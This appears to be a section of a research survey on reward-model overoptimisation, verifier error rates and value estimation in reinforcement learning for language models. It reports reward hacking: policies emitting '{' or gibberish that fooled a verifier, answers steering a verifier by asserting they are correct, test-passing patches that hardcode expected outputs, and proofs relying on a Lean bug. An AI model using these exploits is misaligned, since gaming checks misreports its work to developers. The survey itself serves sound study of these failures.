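Their model treats optimisation as a selection problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. An annotator compares M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. The policy sees the results and picks a relevant response, but it may diverge by at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that its expected gain over the base policy is at most

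$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain separately by K and by M. For K, it uses a standard inequality that limits how far an average can move when the distribution changes by K nats. With normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, which is σ√(2K) at the best choice of t. For M, the comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected reward of any other response is no better than average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant responses, and the maximum of n normal draws grows only as √(2 log n).

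A simple procedure comes within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when M and K are large. It uses all M comparisons to rank roughly √(2M) responses against each other, and the policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant response that its KL budget allows. The same growth rate holds when the labels are noisy.

The theorem describes a ceiling but doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The proxy in the proof is the exact expected reward given the data, so optimising it harder can't lower the expected true reward, but this isn't guaranteed when the proxy is a trained network.

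Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter policy. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of these comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the peak gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

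A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M was marginally ahead for the smallest proxy. There is therefore strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence that it follows the square root. The experiment covered only best-of-N and a reweighting of the same samples, so we don't know whether the law holds when a policy is trained.

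If it does, collecting more data of the same kind raises the ceiling only slowly. Ignoring p and the constants, going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons would raise it by 3%, and going from a thousand to a million would raise it by 41%. More data also justifies more search, but only if K grows with log M. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, ten times as many comparisons would then support between three and ten times as many candidates.

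The theorem assumes that the annotator's pairs are chosen in advance, so it doesn't limit the value of comparisons between the current policy's own responses. Gao and colleagues estimated that value from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the final gain increases by βd log k. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 1.08 to 2.57, and each further doubling of the number of rounds would add 0.75. Gao and colleagues did not test their assumptions that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The estimate must also fail for large k, because each round becomes too short for the formula to apply.

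### Accurate rankings can still teach slowly

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, but the policy gradient depends on them. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives them all scores between 0.500 and 0.501, every advantage is tiny and the policy barely changes.

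Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make this precise with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V to the power −1/3, where V is the variance of the proxy reward across the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to raising the true reward as well as the proxy reward, however accurate the proxy is.

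In the main experiment, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, after putting all the scores on a common scale. Another reward model stood in for the true reward. These are four of the seven signals:

| Training signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
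| Proxy trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed signal raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy worked better than the true reward. Across the seven signals, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is partly an artefact of including the compressed signal. Accuracy mattered more as training continued, and with the proxies the true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes fell.

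The best reward model also depends on the policy, since a model may separate one policy's typical responses well but give another's nearly equal scores. Best-of-N search uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the gaps between scores. A reward model that is ideal for search can therefore be poor for training. GRPO should reduce this conflict because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform compression of the scores. The main experiment used RLOO, a related method without that division.

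Accuracy on a fixed test set can also mislead because the policy's responses change during training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge.

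In one run with 4-billion-parameter models, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. A policy trained with this judge peaked at 803 rating points, then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy trained with the untrained judge reached at the same step. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the drop. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

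### Do ensembles and KL penalties help?

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can serve as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores.

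In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, neither the minimum nor the penalised mean showed any overoptimisation. The plain mean did when the labels were noisy, because one model's large overestimate can still pull the average up. In PPO training, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a KL penalty of weight 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

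Taking the minimum of the five models' scores protects the policy from an error only if at least one model doesn't make it. Models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels are likely to share some errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles work better when each member has its own pretraining run, which takes far more compute than changing the seed only for the final stage of training.

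A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model trained, but it does not correct the reward model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping. Training settled at a smaller KL distance, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter policy exploited a 14-billion-parameter judge in much the same way at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty can also prevent useful changes. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies verifiable rewards, a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

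Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change in the response causes a large change in score. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics with a language model as judge, the gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed, and adding the gradient penalty prevented the collapse. On several tasks, they report better results than with a KL penalty. Their argument doesn't cover errors that are broad and flat, such as a steady preference for longer answers.

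### Why DeepSeek-R1 used both kinds of reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek dealt with these problems in a 671-billion-parameter model, far larger than any other policy in this section. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. A program checked final answers or ran test cases, and a second term rewarded the required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more compute and complicated the process.

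With only rule-based rewards, the preliminary model R1-Zero could train for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But it was weak at writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed languages within a response.

For general requests, DeepSeek therefore trained the final R1 model with two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

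DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This is a developer's report, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the pattern in the smaller experiments. A learned reward can be useful for a limited amount of optimisation, but R1 got most of its reasoning training from a signal that could usefully be optimised much further.

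### Ranking responses within a verifier's verdict

The two signals can also score the same response. Simply adding them has a drawback, because a high enough score from the reward model can outweigh the verifier's rejection. *Hybrid Reinforcement* introduces a method called HERO that rules this out. It first splits a group of rollouts into those that an answer-matching program accepted and those it rejected. Within each subgroup, it rescales the reward model's scores to a narrow range:

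$$\text{rejected: }[-\alpha,\ \alpha]\qquad\text{accepted: }[1-\beta,\ 1+\beta]$$

These α and β are chosen settings, unrelated to the coefficients of the overoptimisation laws. Suppose both are 0.05, the accepted responses have reward-model scores of 6 and 2, and the rejected ones have 8 and 1. The accepted responses then receive rewards of 1.05 and 0.95, and the rejected ones receive 0.05 and −0.05, so the rejected response with a score of 8 still ranks below both accepted ones. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

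A group in which every attempt fails now has unequal rewards, so it can contribute to the update. This removes the main weakness of a 0/1 reward but gives the reward model more influence than the narrow range suggests. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, differences of a few hundredths become full-sized advantages. When every attempt in a group gets the same verdict, the reward model alone would then determine which attempts the policy learns to repeat.

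The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time, with AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 48.2% on four test sets with easily checked answers and 47.1% on two with answers that are hard to check. Afterwards the averages were:

| Training problems | Test answers | Reward model only | Program only | HERO |
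|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, and it gained most from training problems that the program could check well. On problems that were hard to check, its lead over the reward model alone was less than three points. Weighted sums of the two signals averaged 55.9 to 58.7 on the easily checked tests, compared with HERO's 62.0. Most of the benefit came from ranking the rejected responses. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one of 72 billion parameters made little difference.

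Training on the reward model alone also led to overoptimisation. When the training problems were hard to check, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, was about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. The table's figures for that setting presumably come from an earlier checkpoint. When the training problems were easy to check, accuracy didn't collapse with the same reward model but settled at about 80%.

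The gains were smaller and less consistent for an 8-billion-parameter model from another family. HERO again had the best average in every setting, but on one test set it scored 28.4%, below the 29.6% from the reward model alone and the 31.6% from the program alone. That set has only 250 problems, so differences of this size may be due to chance. HERO also can't correct the program's mistakes when a group contains both accepted and rejected responses. A correct response that the program wrongly rejects still earns less than every response it accepts, so HERO depends on the program's accuracy.

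## What do verifiers check, and how often are they wrong?

Every verifier checks something narrower than correctness, and most of its errors come from the difference.

| Verifier | What it tests | What it doesn't test | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Whether the final answer matches a reference under fixed rules | The reasoning, and whether the reference is right | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms |
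| Model-based verifier | Whether a language model judges the answer equivalent to the reference | The same | Accepts wrong answers, sometimes even meaningless ones |
| Test suite | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs | Accepts incomplete programs, and rejects correct ones that differ from the author's |
| Proof checker | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Whether the statement expresses the intended problem | Very few about the proof, but errors in both directions about the problem |

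Papers usually report *precision*, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Recall is the true positive rate, but precision doesn't directly give the false positive rate because it also depends on how often the policy's responses are correct.

### Answer matchers

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. The simplest matchers compare strings, while others parse mathematical notation and test whether the two expressions are equal.

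Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular matchers on answers to problems from four mathematics training sets and one general science set. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, precision was at least 0.98 everywhere. Recall was much less consistent:

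| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

In one false negative, the reference was π/4 and the response gave the same angle as 45°.

Many rejections have more trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest scores came from two settings of the same library, math-verify, and those settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. At the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a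 rejection. The results show that much of the problem is easy to fix, but they are not error rates for training, because real responses don't contain such rewrites in the same proportions.

Matchers can also accept wrong answers. One of the four matchers allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. Xin tested it with answers that were off by one. It accepted all 206 where the reference answer was at least 10,000 and none of the 1,081 where it was smaller, for an average false positive rate of 16%.

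Gupta and Joshi's survey cites *TinyV* (2026), which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. That is a share of the rejections. The false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected, could be much lower or higher, depending on how many correct responses the matcher accepted. The survey also cites *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which found that 16.4% of a set of answers marked wrong were correct, because the reference answer was incomplete or the matcher failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

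### Language models as verifiers

A language model can recognise that 45° equals π/4 without a special rule for angles. *Generative* verifiers write out reasoning before giving a verdict, while *discriminative* verifiers give the verdict directly.

Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches in a hybrid verifier. The Hugging Face matcher checks each answer first, and a language model rechecks only those the matcher rejects. On DeepScaleR problems, adding a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters raised recall from 0.935 to 0.968 and lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.986.

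They then used the verifiers as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on DeepScaleR. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 41.0 before training. The best checkpoint scored 55.0 with the matcher alone and 57.3 with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time.

To build a more accurate verifier, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. They also tried two existing verifiers, the generative general-verifier and the discriminative xVerify. The precision and recall below are averages over the four mathematics sets and cover only answers that the matcher had not accepted. The attack column gives the highest success rate among six kinds of deliberately misleading answer.

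| Model in the hybrid | Precision | Recall | Most successful attack | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning model, 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.5% | 57.0 |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% | Not reported |

Fine-tuning the verifier improved its precision and recall but made it worse as a reward. The reward surged after about 450 training iterations, and GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's responses later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The score of 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint, so the policy at the end of the run was worse.

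The same thing happened on two other training sets. With Skywork-OR1, the best score was 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier, 58.7 with the matcher alone and 60.6 with general-verifier. After training on general science, the scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, were 35.9 with the fine-tuned verifier, 41.4 with the matcher alone and 45.0 with general-verifier. The untrained policy had scored 36.4. General-verifier's lead over the matcher on this test is only about seven questions.

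The discriminative verifier, xVerify, was much more reliable. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it in the hybrid, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o. The policy reached 21.7% accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, slightly above the 20.4% reached with the general reasoning model. Their explanation is that an answer can steer a generative verifier's reasoning before the verdict, for example by opening with an assurance that the answer is correct, whereas a discriminative verifier writes no reasoning to steer.

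xVerify was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Some generative verifiers are also hard to fool. None of the six attacks fooled the general 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 more than 1.3% of the time, although one fooled the mathematics version of the same size 37.8% of the time. Attack success rates were also a poor guide to what happened in training. The general 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted meaningless symbols in 23.6% of trials, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version, but the policy never learned to exploit this weakness in the general model. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak.

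A language model's errors are easier to see when no matcher accepts the easy cases first. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2026). A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

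### Answers that are mathematical objects

Rules work best on short answers, so most training sets use numbers, multiple-choice options and short phrases as answers. Multiple-choice answers are very easy to score, but they change the task because a model can work backwards from the options. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions whose answers are expressions. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and that of Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 55.6%.

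Without multiple-choice options, a verifier has to compare equations, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, which can take many equivalent forms. Human annotators reviewed 168 answers on which math-verify and o3 disagreed, and found o3 right in 158 cases and math-verify in ten. This strongly favours o3 for such answers but doesn't give an error rate for either verifier, because the sample excludes every answer on which they agreed, including any that both got wrong.

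The choice of verifier also mattered in training, where the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave the best results. With it, four policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters gained between 7 and 18 points on problems of this kind. Since o3 judged the test answers, errors it shares with GPT-OSS-120B could have inflated those gains.

### Test suites

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, has two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that one set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes before the fix and should still pass afterwards.

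*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Few test suites reliably meet either condition.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong solutions that pass the tests in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that engineers had already screened by hand. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and wrote up to three patches intended to pass without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches and compared those that passed with the reference fix on additional inputs. One passing patch returned a fixed value for every input of a certain type because the test expected that value.

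On 11 tasks, or 22.4%, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. An earlier version of the audit put the figure at 28.6%, but on three of those tasks the only passing "exploits" were the reference fix itself. The rate also depends heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently | Tasks where the difference affects an input in the bug report |
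|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row most closely matches a policy in training, which doesn't see the reference. The right-hand column is stricter, because a patch can behave differently from the reference on some unusual input and still be a valid fix.

These percentages measure how many tasks have a weakness that an attacker can find. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often ordinary attempts pass wrongly, based on an audit of 4,487 passing solutions by leading models on five benchmarks. For each solution, a language model wrote new tests for requirements the solution seemed to have missed. The method kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and a second model checked that each test concerned something the task required. By this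 standard, 34.4% of the passing solutions were wrong. In one task, the official tests checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another, so a model passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable.

Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing solutions on DeepSWE, but Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models and attempts, but the gap seems to come mainly from what each counted as an error. In Rajan's sample, 542 solutions (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement in the instructions. Successive reviews by language models then dismissed nearly all of these differences as harmless or too uncertain. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound. No person labelled the disputed cases, so the true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

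Wrong solutions also get into training data. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding model, choosing only patches whose text differed from the reference fix. A language model classified 6.9% of them as wrong. In a second training set, the figure was 5.4%.

Tests also reject correct programs. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One suite, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the sample consisted of tasks that o3 often failed. The flawed tasks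 found so far make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents did so in 4.1%. Most of the other flaws penalised correct work. Developers wrote many of the tests to check one change in their own project, so the tests may require details of that change and ignore parts of the task that the developers took for granted.

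Tests written by language models can wrongly reject correct code even more often. When Rajan asked a model for tests that would block known exploits, 61.9% of those that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. Tests can also accept wrong code, even after careful revision. The developers of SWE-Bench Pro V2 had spent hundreds of hours on repairs, but when Rajan sampled 100 of its tasks, the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch.

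### Proof checkers

The kernel of the proof assistant Lean is a small program that checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. It is the most reliable verifier available if the statement faithfully translates the original problem, but it does not check the translation.

Translation into Lean can introduce errors that are hard to spot. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something else. Other translations leave out an assumption, or include an inequality but not the cases in which the two sides are equal.

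Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five collections of formal problems in 13 versions, about 10,000 statements in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable proof of the defect. These counts don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap, one statement can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are false alarms. Also, 208 of the 398 proven defects come from ProverBench, a collection of only 325 problems in which the checks found 199 uses of axioms. An axiom is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, so if the environment contains one that asserts the theorem, a model can "prove" the theorem by citing it.

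Unfaithful statements cause both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. If a statement is false, the checker will reject every attempt, even by a policy that could solve the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective problems on which two provers, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, had scored zero. One then solved three of them and the other solved two. If a statement is too weak, the checker accepts a proof of something easier than the intended problem. Correcting the weak statements in the ProofNet collection lowered the provers' success rates. The two effects partly cancel, so an overall score can look reasonable even when many statements are defective.

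These errors affect training differently. A false statement produces only groups of attempts that all fail, so it mainly wastes compute. A proof of a weakened statement is still valid mathematics, even if it is easier than intended. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction and the policy may learn to look for contradictions.

Errors become more common when the translation is automatic. Gupta and Joshi cite *JURY-RL* (2026), whose system translates a model's answer into Lean and then tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong.

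The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in one command let a proof appear successful without the kernel's normal verification. At least three proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug.

Translation is less of a problem when the response is an object that a program can test directly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a separate program for each theorem to check proposed counterexamples. One of the researchers reviewed 177 verdicts on a policy's outputs and found no errors caused by these programs. If those verdicts were a random sample, this would suggest an error rate below about 1.7%.

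### Error rates change as the policy improves

Most of these error rates are for a fixed set of responses. The policy's responses change during training, so the rates can change even if the verifier stays the same.

Suppose a matcher wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers that are plain numbers and 40% of those that are complicated expressions. If 5% of the policy's correct answers are complicated, the overall false negative rate is 3.9%. If the policy learns to solve harder problems and that share rises to 30%, the rate rises to 13.4%. Huang and colleagues observed a similar pattern across models. The Hugging Face matcher's recall averaged 0.92 on the two strongest reasoning models they tested and was higher on weaker ones.

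A stronger model's mistakes can also be harder to recognise. Gupta and Joshi report results from *Variation in Verification* (2026), which studied language models that judge solutions without a reference answer. One verifier rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The false negative rate was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. These figures may not apply to the verifiers described above, which have a reference answer that should make judging easier. Gupta and Joshi treat the idea that error rates also change for verifiers with a reference as a hypothesis that still needs to be measured directly during training.

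Training also changes how often a verifier is wrong, because it favours whatever the verifier accepts. If one response in 10,000 in a test set is just "{", always accepting it barely lowers the verifier's measured precision. But once the policy is rewarded for that response during training, it may become the most common one. Some false negatives become rarer for the same reason. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies have learned to put their answers in the box that math-verify looks for.

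Huang and colleagues monitored this by comparing the average reward from the verifier with the average reward based on GPT-4o's judgements. The difference between the two averages is

$$\text{share of responses wrongly accepted}-\text{share wrongly rejected}$$

In the general science run, the difference reached about 0.2, so if GPT-4o was right, at least 20% of all responses were false positives. A difference close to zero is harder to interpret, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out. To measure the two rates separately, researchers have to label individual responses from the current policy.

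## How can a signal guide search through unfinished solutions?

An outcome verifier can't score a solution until it's finished. A tree search has to choose among unfinished solutions, so it needs an estimate of how each one is likely to end.

### Estimating the value of a partial solution

The *value* of a partial solution, or prefix, is the average reward the policy will earn if it continues from there. With a 0/1 reward, this is the probability of reaching a correct answer:

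$$V(x,y_{1:h})=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\mid y_{1:h}\big]$$

Here $y_{1:h}$ is the first h steps of the response and R is the verifier's reward for the finished response. A popular way to estimate V, which Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe, is to fit a network to Monte Carlo rollouts:

1. Sample solutions from the policy and cut each one into steps, for example at line breaks.
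2. From the end of each step, have the policy finish the solution several times.
3. Run the verifier on every finished solution and record the share that pass.
4. Train a network to predict that share from the text of the prefix.

The trained network can then score a new prefix without any rollouts.

If six of eight continuations from a prefix pass, its estimated success rate is 0.75, with a standard error of 0.15. Halving that error would take four times as many rollouts, although the network averages out some of the noise across similar prefixes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues say in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) that methods of this kind need about ten times as many rollouts as scoring whole responses. The estimates also go out of date during training, because a prefix that a weak policy can rarely complete may be easy for a stronger one.

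*AutoPSV* (2024) avoids the need for several rollouts per prefix by training a network to predict the final result from every prefix of ordinary solutions. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average result, so with enough data the network learns the probability of success even if it sees only one continuation of each prefix.

### A small search tree

Under UCT, the selection rule given earlier, a branch's priority is its average result so far plus a bonus of $c\sqrt{\ln N/n}$, where n counts visits to the branch and N counts visits to its parent. Suppose c = 0.5 and the search has made ten visits in total to three possible first steps. Each visit ended with a rollout that the verifier scored 0 or 1.

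| First step | Visits | Passes | Average | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 |

The search picks C, which has a lower average than A but fewer visits. If the new rollout fails, C's average drops to 0.33 and its priority to 0.78, so the search picks A next.

Two second steps, A1 and A2, follow A. A1 has passed in two of three visits and A2 in one of two, so their priorities are 1.03 and 0.95, and the search continues from A1. If that rollout fails, the search records the failure at both A1 and A. A still has the highest priority of the first steps, at 0.82, but A2 now ranks above A1. If A2 fails as well, A has passed in only three of seven visits, and its priority falls to 0.73, below the 0.80 of B and C. The search then moves to B or C but can return to A later.

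With a value network, the search can skip the rollout and record the network's estimate for the new prefix. This saves most of the computation, but any error in the estimate affects the average of every node above it.

### Value, correctness and progress

A score for a step can mean different things. *Correctness* is whether the step follows from what came before. *Value* is the chance of success after the step. *Progress* is the change in value that the step produces, which reinforcement learning calls the step's advantage. They can disagree, as in this invented solution:

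| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem as an equation | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finds a useful substitution | Yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Makes a sign error | No | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Finds and fixes the error | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Expands everything into a long expression | Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The last step is valid algebra, but it makes success less likely. Cui and colleagues point out that a wrong step can also help if it leads the policy to rule out a bad approach.

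*AutoPSV* uses changes in value to label steps as correct or incorrect. It places the first error at the step where the estimated chance of success falls by more than a set threshold. This would catch the sign error, but without that error, it might mark the long expression as a mistake.

A search needs values, because it has to decide which prefix to continue. For training, progress is safer. Over a complete solution, the progress of the steps adds up to

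$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}(V_h-V_{h-1})=R-V_0$$

where $V_0$ is the value before the first step, and the value after the last step is simply the reward R. Since $V_0$ is the same for every solution to a prompt, the policy with the most total progress is also the policy with the highest success rate.

Rewarding a policy with the value of each step can favor a longer approach over a more reliable one. Suppose one approach takes two steps, with values of 0.9 and 1, and another takes ten steps, each with a value of 0.8. The values total 1.9 for the first approach and 8 for the second, so the policy would learn the second, even though it fails a fifth of the time.

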